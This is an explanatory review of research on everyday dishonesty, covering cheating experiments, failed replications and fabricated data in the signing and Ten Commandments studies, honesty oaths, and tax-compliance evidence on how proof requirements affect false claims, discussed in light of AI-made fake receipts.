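An average doesn't show how each person cheated. Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues used a virtual coin to find out in *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*. They asked 178 people, some in a laboratory and some on Mechanical Turk, to toss it on their own phones, using the researchers' website or any similar one. White paid a $5 bonus and black paid nothing extra. Participants believed that nobody else could see the toss, but the researchers' website recorded it. The table excludes people whose first toss was white.

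| What participants did | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed black and reported it | 41% | 37% |
| Tossed black, then kept tossing until white came up | 17% | 7% |
| Tossed black and reported white | 23% | 7% |
| Reported white without tossing | 19% | 49% |

About 60% were less than fully honest. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the table includes everyone who never tossed in that group, although about half of them would have won with an honest toss. The researchers also excluded 28 people who neither used the website nor answered within five seconds, since they might have tossed a real coin.

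A second experiment, with 172 people and a virtual die, found more honesty. Among those who did not roll the best-paying number, 64% in the laboratory and 57% online reported honestly. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that this was because most rolls paid something, so honest people gave up less money. The same types of cheater appeared, and some again claimed less than the maximum payment.

The people who kept tossing are the most surprising. The instructions allowed one toss, so they broke the rules, but they could truthfully say that the coin had come up white. Lying would have been quicker, but they avoided it, perhaps because a plain lie for $5 would have made them think less of themselves. Making lies easier offers such people little, since they already had an easy lie available and didn't use it. The online participants who never tossed had the opposite attitude and wouldn't spend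 even a few seconds on the chance of winning honestly.

### Differences between societies

In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) ran the die-roll task with 2,568 students in 23 countries. They compared the results with an index of how common rule-breaking, such as corruption, had been in each country in 2003, when the students were too young to have contributed to it. Students from countries with less rule-breaking were more honest. They conclude that weak institutions might damage people's personal honesty as well as the economy. If so, a workplace or university where fake documents became common could gradually make its members less honest. But the evidence is correlational, so other differences between the countries could explain the pattern.

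The differences between countries are also modest. Abeler and colleagues report that no country's average standardized report was much above 50%, so even in the least honest samples people gave up about half of what lying could have earned them. Gerlach and colleagues cite a comparison of coin-flip results across several countries that found no link with corruption.

Evidence on whether people copy the dishonesty around them is mixed. Abeler and colleagues found no sign of it in their experiment. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (2026) found some copying in a much smaller sample of 31 people. When deciding alone, participants cheated in 55% of trials at the start, 70% in the part with a dishonest group, and 60% in the part with an honest one.

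People's stated views on cheating are a poor guide to their behavior. Aycinena, Rentschler and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms and dishonesty across societies*, asked people about tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Those with very strict attitudes toward these acts were more likely to lie as much as they could, and countries with more such people had more rule-breaking. Surveys that ask employees or students whether it is wrong to cheat with AI may therefore reveal little about how many do it.

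### Whether laboratory liars cheat elsewhere

Rolling a die for a few dollars is an odd situation, so researchers have checked whether people who lie in it also cheat in ordinary life. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) tested public transport passengers. According to an earlier summary, *Can Cheating in the Lab Predict Fraud in Real Settings?*, they approached people getting off vehicles in a large French city and measured fare-dodging by what passengers admitted and by whether they could present a valid ticket at the end of the experiment.

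Passengers who cheated in the laboratory tasks also tended to dodge fares. However, fare dodgers whom inspectors had just fined behaved more honestly in the tasks than other fare dodgers, except when the researchers put the task in a realistic context. Dai and colleagues also found that fare dodgers who cared about their social image cheated less when the experimenter could check the result afterward. Laboratory honesty thus seems to reflect a person's recent experience and fear of exposure as well as a lasting trait.

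Abeler and colleagues cite this study and five others as evidence that behavior in such tasks correlates with cheating outside them. In one of the five, Cohn and Maréchal gave 162 pupils in Switzerland a coin-toss task and found that those who cheated on it were also more likely to misbehave at school. Most of these studies are small, and publication bias could affect them as it affects the rest of the field.

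A correlation also shows only who is more likely to cheat, not how many people will. About half of the participants in die-roll experiments lie when they have most to gain, but only 7% of the people in Karstedt and Farrall's survey admitted to padding an insurance claim. Effort could explain some of that gap, as could fear of prosecution, a lack of accidents to claim for, and reluctance to admit the offense.

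### What the tasks leave out

The stakes in these experiments are low, and Kajackaite and Gneezy wondered what would happen if a lie paid $500. This limitation matters less for everyday dishonesty than for serious fraud, since a fake dinner receipt is worth about as much as their top prize.

The absence of a victim is probably not a serious flaw either. Besides Kajackaite and Gneezy's two-player game, Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant, and people lied about as much as when it came from the experimenter. The sender-receiver game is a partial exception, since each extra dollar a lie would cost the receiver lowered the share of false messages by about one percentage point. In any case, taking money from an employer or insurer is more like taking it from the experimenter than from another student.

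Participants also have to notice that they could lie, because the instructions don't mention it. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to predict other people's claims, and 12 expected every amount to come up equally often, as if nobody would lie. News stories about AI-made receipts could give the idea to people who had never thought of it, which no reduction in effort would do.

The most important thing these experiments leave out is supporting documents. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) opens with tax returns and insurance claims, as such studies often do, but people may have to support those with paperwork. A forged receipt stays on file and may be harder to excuse than a misreported roll. If so, fewer people will forge a receipt than misreport a roll for the same $50, however little effort the forgery takes.

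## Replication failures and fabricated data in dishonesty research

Two famous experiments suggested that a small cue can keep people honest, but neither result held up when researchers repeated the work with far more participants. In one, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments stopped cheating. In the other, which contained fabricated data, people who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form reportedly lied less than people who signed at the bottom. If such cues worked, self-image would be a strong restraint and might stop people from faking receipts however easy that became.

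### The Ten Commandments experiment

Mazar and colleagues ran the experiment in a single session with 229 students, who worked through a booklet of tasks. On one page, they had to list as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The students then had four minutes to solve up to 20 matrices, and the researchers promised two randomly chosen students $10 for each matrix they solved. Half handed in their worksheets, while the others tore theirs out, kept them, and reported only a score, so they could overclaim without anyone knowing.

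Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed 2.77 matrices on average, and those who recalled books claimed 4.22. The reminder seemed to eliminate cheating. By April 2018 other researchers had cited the paper more than 1,600 times, and one group had used it in policy recommendations to President Obama. Ariely also described the experiment in a popular book. Collins (2018), in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?*, noticed that the book gives the number of participants as 450, which matches a later experiment in the original paper.

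Verschuere and colleagues recruited 25 laboratories in 13 countries for the registered replication report, a format in which many laboratories repeat a published study under one protocol fixed in advance. The three original researchers provided their materials and approved the protocol. The main analysis covers 4,674 students at 19 laboratories that met the entry criteria or obtained an exception before anyone saw the results. The table shows the average number of matrices that students claimed to have solved, except that for students in the original study who could not cheat, it shows the average number they solved correctly.

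| Task beforehand | Could they cheat? | Original, 2008 | Replication, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled ten books | Yes | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Recalled ten books | No | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Recalled the Ten Commandments | Yes | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Recalled the Ten Commandments | No | 3.12 | 3.20 |

The replication column gives every laboratory equal weight. When Verschuere and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise laboratories, students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more matrices after recalling the commandments than after recalling books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). So the reminder might have lowered claims by about a tenth of a matrix at most, whereas the original experiment found a drop of 1.45. The reminded students claimed less in seven of the 19 laboratories, but the difference was never statistically significant.

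Amir, Mazar and Ariely wrote a reply that, by Collins's account, dwelt on differences in context. The contexts did differ. The original study took place more than ten years earlier at an elite university, and nobody had kept a record of the other tasks in its booklet. But if context mattered that much, the results should have varied between laboratories in countries as different as Turkey and Sweden, and they varied no more than expected by chance. The effect was also no larger where students were more religious.

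### How little the students cheated

The replication also found less cheating than the original study among students who had recalled books, though this drew less attention. Those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more matrices than those who handed in their worksheets (interval −0.03 to 0.34), compared with 1.16 more in the original. With a maximum claim of 20 matrices, the standardized report fell from about 7% to about 1%. Gerlach and colleagues found an average of 17% for matrix tasks.

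The payment rule gave the students little reason to cheat. Only two of the 229 students won, so each falsely claimed matrix was worth about 9 cents on average. Each laboratory in the replication tested more than 200 people under the same rule, so a false claim there was worth at most about 10 cents. Because the incentives were so similar, weak temptation can't explain why the original students appeared to cheat more.

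The size of the gap also depends on how researchers score the students who could not cheat. A student who hands in a worksheet can still overcount, by mistake or in the hope that nobody will check. When Verschuere and colleagues counted only these students' correct answers, as the original researchers had, the gap grew to 0.56 matrices, about half the original. They warn that some of this gap may come from students who solved a matrix without circling the two numbers. On the same measure, students who had recalled the commandments overclaimed by 0.83 matrices, no less than students without the moral reminder.

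### What remains of self-concept maintenance

If the students hardly cheated, the reminder had almost no cheating to reduce, so the replication provides little evidence about how reminders affect people who are tempted. If they cheated by about half a matrix, the reminder did not stop them. Either way, the replication removes the best-known evidence that thinking about moral standards prevents cheating.

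The claim that moral reminders reduce cheating is only one part of self-concept maintenance, which also holds that people relabel small dishonest acts as something more innocent. The replication did not vary how easy the cheating was to excuse or how much each matrix paid, so it did not test the theory's claims about either. It also tested only one kind of reminder, a religious one.

The laboratory experiments found modest cheating, as the theory predicts, but the same result would appear if most students were unwilling to lie for 10 cents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether many people each cheated a little or a few people cheated a lot. They could not find this out in these experiments, because the students who could cheat had kept their worksheets.

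The theory may still be right, but the case for it now depends more on other tasks, such as the die roll. Many liars in that task claim less than the maximum, but a wish to look honest to others can also explain this.

### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign tax returns and insurance forms at the end, after any lying is done. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed moving the signature to the start. In the first experiment, 101 participants earned $1 for each number puzzle they said they had solved, then threw away their worksheets. A code on each worksheet let the experimenters check the true score. Participants also filled in a mock tax form with their earnings and the cost of traveling to the laboratory.

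Seventy-nine percent of those who signed at the bottom overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. People who signed at the bottom claimed an average of $9.62 for travel, compared with $5.27 for those who signed at the top. A second experiment, with 60 people, gave a similar result.

The third experiment came closest to everyday dishonesty. In it, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings on a form. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles since their previous report, and those who signed at the bottom 23,671. Drivers who admit to more miles can expect to pay more for insurance, so the researchers took the 10% difference as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

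Max Bazerman, one of the original researchers, worked with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans to extend the finding to online forms, but they could not reproduce it. After repeated failures with die rolls and anagrams, they asked the rest of the original team to join them in repeating the first experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports the six studies, which had 5,794 participants in total.

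The direct replication had 1,235 participants and a preregistered analysis. Signing first had no detectable effect on how many people cheated, how much they overclaimed or what travel costs they reported. The difference in claimed scores was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the original. A lack of cheating might explain the Ten Commandments result but not this one, because 56% of the comparison group cheated. Kristal and colleagues also found no effect with different tasks, with prizes of up to $50, on paper or on screen.

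Kristal and colleagues also reexamined the insurance experiment. Customers who signed at the bottom started with an average of 15,342 more miles on the odometer than those who signed at the top. With more than 13,000 customers, the two groups should have had nearly the same starting mileage if the insurer had assigned the forms at random. Kristal and colleagues suspected that the random assignment had failed, and they put the data online.

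### Fabricated data in the signing study

In 2021, Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, showed that the miles customers had supposedly driven in the data were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance, and few cover 45,000 miles between reports, but in this file 45,000 was as common as 15,000. The same even spread, which is what a spreadsheet's random-number function produces, appeared for all four cars that a customer could list.

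Real customers would also be expected to round some of their handwritten odometer readings, because people often round large numbers. The first set of readings contained many round numbers, but the second, which the researchers had used to calculate the miles driven, did not.

One of the original researchers called the analysis completely convincing in a statement quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The researcher said that they, Shu and Gino had asked for a retraction on 22 July 2021. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September, according to a note by Mazar (2023) on a website where Gino's co-authors record the status of their joint papers.

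Ariely, who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating the data and said that the company had supplied them. He told BuzzFeed News that he wasn't concerned about his reputation, because "science works over time and things fix themselves." Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, say they do not know who fabricated the data. They rule out Ariely's co-authors because emails and file records show that the data reached the team from Ariely's computer.

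The same post concludes that someone else had tampered with the data from the first experiment, which had 101 participants. The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by identification number, but eight rows were duplicates or out of order. Those eight participants showed a very large effect of signing first.

An Excel file contains a hidden list of the order in which to calculate its formulas. Moving a row does not change that order, so the list can reveal where a row used to be. For example, participant 7 appeared in the group that signed at the bottom, but the list placed participant 7 between participants 3 and 10, who were in the group that did not sign. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues infer that someone moved people between groups by hand. They report that Francesca Gino, then at the University of North Carolina, was the only author involved in collecting and analyzing the data for that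 experiment. Gino denies fabricating data.

### Harvard's findings against Francesca Gino

Gino, who became a professor at Harvard Business School, studied why people lie and cheat. In autumn 2021 the three bloggers gave Harvard a report on four papers she co-authored, including the signing paper. Harvard's investigators wrote a 1,288-page report, which became public during the lawsuit that followed.

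A forensic firm that Harvard hired compared the published data from one of the papers, published in 2020, with the original file in Gino's online survey account. Simmons (2024) argues in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that the two files show exactly how someone changed the answers to produce the published result, and that Gino's explanation is extremely implausible.

Harvard's investigation found that Gino's research rested on falsified data. The business school put her on leave for two years, took away her endowed chair and required her to request retractions. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure, an extremely rare step (Carapezza, 2025). Journals have retracted all four papers.

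Gino has denied the allegations and sued Harvard in August 2023. That October, she said on her website that Harvard had examined the wrong dataset and that the correct one fully matched the published results. Harvard responded that Gino had fabricated that file and put it on her laptop, as Simonsohn (2026) recounts in *Metadata Falsificada*. Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her was still pending at the end of November 2026.

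On 2 November 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. Joun wrote that Harvard's decision had a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims*). He emphasized that the ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct.

Gino then asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) quotes a statement in which she said she was "shocked by the decision" and that the judge had applied the wrong standard. She also argued that only the 2020 study fell within Harvard's six-year limit for such allegations, and that Harvard's finding about that study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' experts disputed.

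The bloggers believe that many more of Gino's papers contain fabricated data. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026), published on 10 November, presents their evidence on a fifth paper, a 2011 study of leadership in which teams folded T-shirts. Adam Grant, a co-author of the study, sent them the published data and an earlier file from a research assistant. Of the 159 participants in both files, 29 had different T-shirt counts, which the bloggers treat as evidence of fraud.

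Ariely has had a second paper retracted, though it was not about dishonesty. The 2002 study, written with Klaus Wertenbroch, found that people did better with evenly spaced deadlines. A replication failed, and Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, concluded that someone had tampered with the data. According to ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026), 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had exactly the same scores on all three tasks as another participant. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 at both authors' request. Ariely said he could not explain the anomalies from his records and memory. He had earlier argued that the files the researchers examined might not contain the actual data.

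### Which findings rest on affected work

People who write about AI and cheating often draw on this literature, so it matters which findings are still usable. The table separates findings that depend on the work described above from those that don't.

| Finding | Main source | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling moral standards stops cheating | The Ten Commandments experiment (2008) | Failed in a 25-laboratory replication |
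| Signing before filling in a form reduces lying | Shu and colleagues | Retracted, and failed in six further studies |
| Cheating makes people more creative | Gino and Wiltermuth (2014) | Retracted |
| Seeing others cheat leads people to cheat | Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), among others | Uncertain |
| Many people lie for money when nobody can check, but most don't lie as much as they could | Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi; Abeler and colleagues | Does not depend on the affected papers |
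| Fear of exposure limits lying for larger prizes | Kajackaite and Gneezy | Does not depend on the affected papers |
| People use excuses to act selfishly | Dana, Weber and Kuang; Larson and Capra | Does not depend on the affected papers |

*Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) examines the five-study paper that reported the creativity result. It presents evidence of fraud in the fourth study, but the retraction covers the whole paper, so the paper doesn't support the claim that people who cheat with AI will become more inventive.

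Whether dishonesty is contagious is harder to judge. In the best-known experiment, an actor posing as a participant cheated openly in front of students working on matrices. The paper is not one of the four that Harvard investigated, but Gino and Ariely are two of its three authors. *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) describes an effort by some of Gino's 148 co-authors to document her joint work with them, which may help to settle such cases. The evidence from other teams is mixed so far, so there is only weak support for predicting that AI fakes will spread among coworkers by imitation.

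The affected papers could also distort the averages in large reviews. The risk is greatest for results from the matrix task, which publication bias already affects most, because both the Ten Commandments experiment and the laboratory studies of signing before reporting used it. The analysis by Abeler and colleagues avoids this problem because it excludes that task.

### Honesty oaths

Kristal and colleagues compared two places for a signature, and they stressed that their results do not apply to honesty oaths in general. An oath is a stronger cue than a list of commandments because it asks people to promise honesty about what they are about to report. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that such promises can make people more honest.

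The largest test is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many interventions at once. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, recruited 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through an online platform. Participants played a tax game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. A group of 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected 21 oaths. Each participant saw one oath or none, so each version had nearly 1,000 people.

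Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. The best oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that people without an oath evaded a little more than 17%. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. An employer who writes a declaration for its expense form therefore can't assume that sensible wording will work.

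These results deserve more trust than those of the original laboratory experiments on signing first, which had only about 30 people per group. However, the sums in the tax game were small, and participants could cheat just by misreporting a number, without forging anything.

Evidence from real tax forms is thinner. Kristal and colleagues mention a British local authority that moved the declaration to the top and saw no significant change. Guatemalan tax officials added a signature prompt before the form, and collections did not rise, though the prompt appeared in a pop-up box that asked people to prove they were human. In the United States, a new prompt at the start of a form reportedly raised the median sales that vendors declared to the government, but the report included no further statistics.

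Under the cost-benefit rule, an oath that works raises the moral cost of lying. Suppose a $50 receipt takes $1 of effort to fake. A worker with a moral cost of $40 gains by faking it, but she would stop if a signed promise raised her moral cost to $50. The promise would not affect a colleague with no moral cost, who would have forged receipts even when it was hard. Oaths should therefore work best on people who are tempted only because faking has become easier. Nobody has tested this with AI-made documents, and employees who tick the same box every month may stop reading it.

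## Evidence on making dishonesty harder or easier

Honesty oaths try to make lying feel more wrong. Image generators instead reduced the effort it takes, *e* in the cost-benefit rule, so the most relevant studies are those where cheating became harder or easier while the reward stayed much the same. Psychologists have tried to create these conditions in the laboratory by keeping people's minds busy, hurrying them, or charging a fee for the chance to cheat. Tax authorities have done so for whole populations by changing the proof that a claim needs.

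### Lying with a busy mind

Lying may take more thought than telling the truth. If it does, people should lie less while doing another mental task. To test this, van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014), in *Limited capacity to lie*, had 173 people roll a die under a cup three times while remembering a string of letters. Half had to remember two letters and half had to remember eight. After the rolls, the computer announced that they would earn one euro per point for the first roll.

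People remembering two letters reported an average of 4.24 for the first roll, and people remembering eight reported 3.60. Honest reports would average 3.5, so the standardized report was about 30% in the first group and 4% in the second. In the two-letter group, 27% reported a 6, compared with 10% in the eight-letter group. The groups did not differ on the two rolls that paid nothing, so the gap on the first roll probably reflects lying for money rather than trouble reading the die.

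Another possible reason for the gap is that participants' pay also depended on how well they did on the memory task. Everyone given two letters remembered them, but only 59% of those given eight reproduced them all in the right order. Someone who doubted her memory had less to gain from falsely reporting a 6, so she might have stayed honest even if lying took no thought. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in most experiments the size of the prize hardly affects how much people lie.

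Three later experiments addressed the problem in stages. In the first, 40 people each reported 90 die rolls while remembering strings of different lengths. They reported lower rolls when the strings were longer, but a roll still paid only if they remembered the right letter. The second, with 46 people, tied the bonus to memory over many rolls, so people no longer had a reason to lie less on the hard ones, and they still reported lower rolls when the strings were longer. In the third, with 66 people, a longer string made no difference overall. It reduced lying when a lie brought a gain but increased it when a lie limited a loss. The samples were small and the effects in the first two experiments were modest, so the evidence that a busy mind makes people more honest is weak.

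### Lying on impulse

Other psychologists expect the opposite. They think the temptation to take the money comes first and people need time and self-control to resist it, so a tired or hurried person should lie more.

Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants to see which side was right. In 30 of them, researchers tired participants beforehand, for example with a tedious task or a lack of sleep. In 14 they set a short deadline, and in seven they loaded participants' memory, as van 't Veer and colleagues had done. The rest encouraged intuitive thinking in other ways, such as testing people in their native language rather than a foreign one.

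The effect of acting on intuition depended on whom the lie harmed. When the money came from something abstract, like the research budget, people whom the researchers had pushed to act on intuition had 46% higher odds of lying. If 30% of people would normally lie, about 38% would lie when acting on intuition. When the lie hurt a particular person, such as another participant, there was no reliable difference. Expense claims fall under the first case because the money comes from a company's budget.

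This finding is uncertain. The results varied widely between experiments. Of the 57 experiments with an abstract victim, the 2014 study by van 't Veer and colleagues pointed most strongly toward honesty, while two further experiments by van 't Veer, from 2015, showed almost no difference. Köbis et al. found no sign of publication bias in the number of people who lied, but they did find it in the size of the lies, where statistically significant results had about five times the odds of publication. On that measure, the most precise experiment with an abstract victim pointed slightly toward honesty.

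Three of the 57 experiments with an abstract victim come from a 2011 paper by Gino, Ariely and two colleagues. The paper is not among the four that Harvard investigated, but in each of its experiments the odds of lying were about three times higher among people with depleted self-control, well above the average effect. These three experiments are too few to produce the overall result by themselves.

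One of the best-known findings has also failed to replicate. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that people lied more about a die roll when they had to answer quickly. In 2020, van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments twice, with far more participants, and time pressure did not increase cheating either time. Among the three most precise experiments with an abstract victim, the one with the largest effect compared native and foreign languages. Some evidence remains that people lie more on impulse when nobody in particular gets hurt, but it comes from a mixture of methods whose results don't agree well.

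### Why mental effort is different from forging

Neither kind of experiment tests the effect of making receipts easier to forge. Remembering eight letters burdens honest and dishonest participants alike, and only while they choose a number to report. Reporting a false 6 takes one keystroke, as does reporting a true 2. Forging a receipt takes work only from someone who has already chosen to lie, and she can put it off or pay a print shop to do it. A memory task may also make it harder to think of excuses, as van 't Veer and colleagues suggest. In that case it makes lying harder to justify rather than more work.

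On both views, AI should make people lie more. If lying takes thought, a chatbot that picks the restaurant, the date and the dishes does some of the thinking. If people lie on impulse, a fast generator leaves them less time to reconsider. The experiments don't show how much more people would lie.

### Paying for the chance to cheat

A closer test puts a price on cheating itself. The second of three experiments in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021) let 501 people in the Czech Republic, mostly students, choose between two versions of a guessing game. In both, they predicted whether each of 12 die rolls would be odd or even. In the honest version they entered each prediction before the roll, while in the cheatable version they made it in their heads and said afterward whether it had been right.

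Each correct prediction paid more than the last, from 5 Czech crowns for the first to 60 for the twelfth (100 crowns were worth about $4.40). An honest player would make about 112 crowns on average in either version, and someone who claimed all 12 predictions were correct would make 390. Everyone tried both versions, then chose between them twice, once when the cheatable version was free and once when it cost 25 crowns. Half of them faced the fee first.

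Both versions paid the same for honest play, so an honest player had no reason to pay the fee for the cheatable one. The fee was small, about a tenth of what a determined liar could gain, but across the two rounds it cut the share of players who chose the cheatable version from about 58% to 38%.

The people who came in only when it was free cheated much less than those who came in both times (see table).

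| Who chose the cheatable version | Round | Average number of correct predictions claimed, out of 12 | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 people who chose it both times | With the fee | 10.48 | 75% |
| The same 144 people | Without the fee | 10.05 | 68% |
| People who chose it only when free, before they had met the fee | Without the fee | 6.83 | 14% |
| People who chose it only when free, after they had met the fee | Without the fee | 7.80 | 30% |
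| Honest play, for comparison | Either | 6.00 | 0% |

This is close to what the cost-benefit rule predicts. A seventh correct prediction added 35 crowns, so someone who meant to overclaim by one would have kept only 10 crowns after the fee, while the fee would hardly have mattered to someone who meant to claim nearly all 12. About half of the people who chose the cheatable version when it was free stayed out when it cost money, but they did only between a sixth and a third of the overclaiming in the free version, and some of them may not have cheated at all.

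If faking receipts follows the same pattern, easier tools will bring in many new cheats who each cheat a little, while persistent cheats will still account for most of the money. An employer who tracks only the total cost might barely notice the increase in the number of people cheating.

The fee also increased claims among the 144 people who chose the cheatable version both times. They earned about 22 crowns more when they had paid, which nearly covered the fee. They may have wanted their money back, or felt that they had paid for permission to cheat. Effort might affect forgers the same way. Someone who has spent an evening on a fake receipt may not want to waste it on a $12 lunch, but might happily use one that took no effort. So as fakes get easier to make, the average amount claimed with each could fall even as the number of fakes rises.

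The order of the rounds mattered too. When the cheatable version was free from the start, 49% chose it, compared with 67% when it became free after a round with a fee. Time alone doesn't explain the rise, because about 38% chose the version with a fee whether it came in the first round or the second. Houdek and colleagues suggest that "free" is more tempting to people who know what it used to cost. They point to an earlier laboratory stealing game in which dishonesty rose once the threat of punishment was removed. People who tried to fake documents in Photoshop before AI made it easy are in the same situation. Some of the effect could therefore fade, since people who start work now have never known forgery to be hard.

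The experiment has limits as a model of forgery. The barrier to cheating was a 25-crown fee rather than skill or time, and people may weigh a small fee differently from an evening's work. Choosing the cheatable version is also not dishonest in itself, and nearly 50 people, oddly, chose it only in the round when it cost them money. Most important, participants never made anything; they paid for a chance to misreport a number in their heads. An experiment could settle the matter by letting two groups earn the same money for handing in a false document and giving only one group a tool that makes the document for them.

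### The missing dependents of 1987

Tax records show what people do when the stakes are real. They also show what happens when the proof for a claim changes overnight.

American taxpayers can lower their tax bill by claiming dependents, mostly children. The 1986 tax reform required them to give a Social Security number for each dependent aged five or over, starting with returns for 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *7 Million ‘Dependents’ Have Vanished After Rule Revised* reported that seven million dependents disappeared from the tax rolls. Each exemption reduced taxable income by $1,900, and the drop in claims brought in an extra $2.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The IRS’ Case of Missing Children*. The extra tax was about $400 for each missing dependent, which is in the range of everyday dishonesty.

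Some of the seven million were real people. A study by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, found that more than 7% were people supported by government programs such as welfare, and another 2% were children claimed by both divorced parents. Some of these taxpayers may have misunderstood the rules, and some parents of real children may have failed to get a number in time. The figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how many false claims the rule stopped.

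Before the change, a taxpayer could claim a false dependent just by listing one on the form. Afterward, the claim required a government-issued number, and getting one for a child who did not exist would have meant deceiving a second agency. The rule made cheating both harder and riskier, so nobody can tell from the fall how much of it came from the added effort and how much from the fear of getting caught. A tool that makes a forged receipt easier to produce usually makes it more convincing too, so its effects on effort and risk are similarly hard to separate.

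LaLumia and Sallee (2013), in *The value of honesty*, used the change to estimate how much people will give up to stay honest. They agree that many filers had been cheating but point out that far more had repeatedly passed up an easy chance to save a substantial sum. Under the cost-benefit rule, a taxpayer who could have saved $400 with little risk and didn't must have had a moral cost above $400, unless she had an exaggerated fear of an audit or had never thought of cheating. They conclude that the value people put on honesty is large on average and varies a great deal from person to person.

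The new rule made tax returns more accurate, but the people who had claimed children they didn't have were presumably no more scrupulous in 1988 than in 1986, although the Los Angeles Times had expected the rule to make Americans "even more honest." They would have had the same reason to cheat if the requirement had gone away. Millions of ordinary taxpayers made a false claim when no proof was needed and stopped when it was required. If AI makes some proofs worthless, it could undo a restraint of this kind.

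### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied the question directly with the Danish tax authority. They took a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and had a randomly chosen half thoroughly audited. The next year, they sent some people in both groups a letter warning of an audit.

The Danish tax authority receives third-party reports of most income, such as wages. For the rest, such as much of the income from self-employment, it has only the taxpayer's own report. The auditors found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties and substantial evasion on self-reported income. Danes evaded little tax overall because third parties report most of their income.

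The randomized part of the experiment supports the same reading. People who had been audited or had received a warning letter declared more self-reported income afterward. Neither treatment changed how much they declared of the income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any cheating for the fear of an audit to reduce.

Comparing the two kinds of income is less reliable than comparing the audited and unaudited halves. People with a lot of self-reported income tend to run their own businesses, and they may differ from employees in their attitude to tax or in how easily they make mistakes. Audits also miss some evasion, particularly of cash income, so the true gap could be wider than the auditors found.

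Even so, the gap is hard to explain by character, because Danes who evade almost nothing on wages don't become less honest when their income comes from another source. Much of what looks like honesty on a Danish tax return is the lack of any chance to lie without the authority noticing. This bears on the worry that generative tools will turn honest people into cheats, because it suggests that some people who seem honest have never had the chance to make much money from a claim that no one would check.

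The tax evidence fits the laboratory evidence. In the die-roll task, where nobody can check, many people lie and many don't, and the taxpayers LaLumia and Sallee studied divide in a similar way. Together with the Danish audits, these results suggest that a sizable minority cheats when a claim needs no support, that outside confirmation stops most of them, and that the majority would be honest either way.

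### Which kinds of proof AI weakens

The tax cases cover most of the ways a claimant can back up a claim, and AI affects them very differently.

| What supports the claim | Example | What a cheat has to do | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A dependent on a US tax return before 1987 | State the falsehood | Almost nothing |
| A document from the claimant | A restaurant receipt | Produce something that looks right | A great deal |
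| A number the checker can look up | A Social Security number | Find a number that matches a real record | Little |
| A direct report from someone else | Wages that an employer reports | Persuade the employer to lie as well | Little |

Receipts and wage reports are both documentation, but only the receipt is handled by the person who gains from it. Even a perfect AI-generated image of a pay slip won't matter to the tax authority, which already has the figure from the employer. The same is true of the digital receipts that some companies now get directly from merchants. A Social Security number is an intermediate case. The taxpayer supplies it, but it is useful as proof only because the government can check it against its own records.

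AI therefore makes claims that rest on receipts, photographs and letters harder to check, somewhat like claims for dependents before 1987, when the checker had little more than the taxpayer's word. They are still easier to check than those claims were, because an auditor can call the real restaurant named on a fake receipt, and the receipt may conflict with the employee's calendar or card statement.

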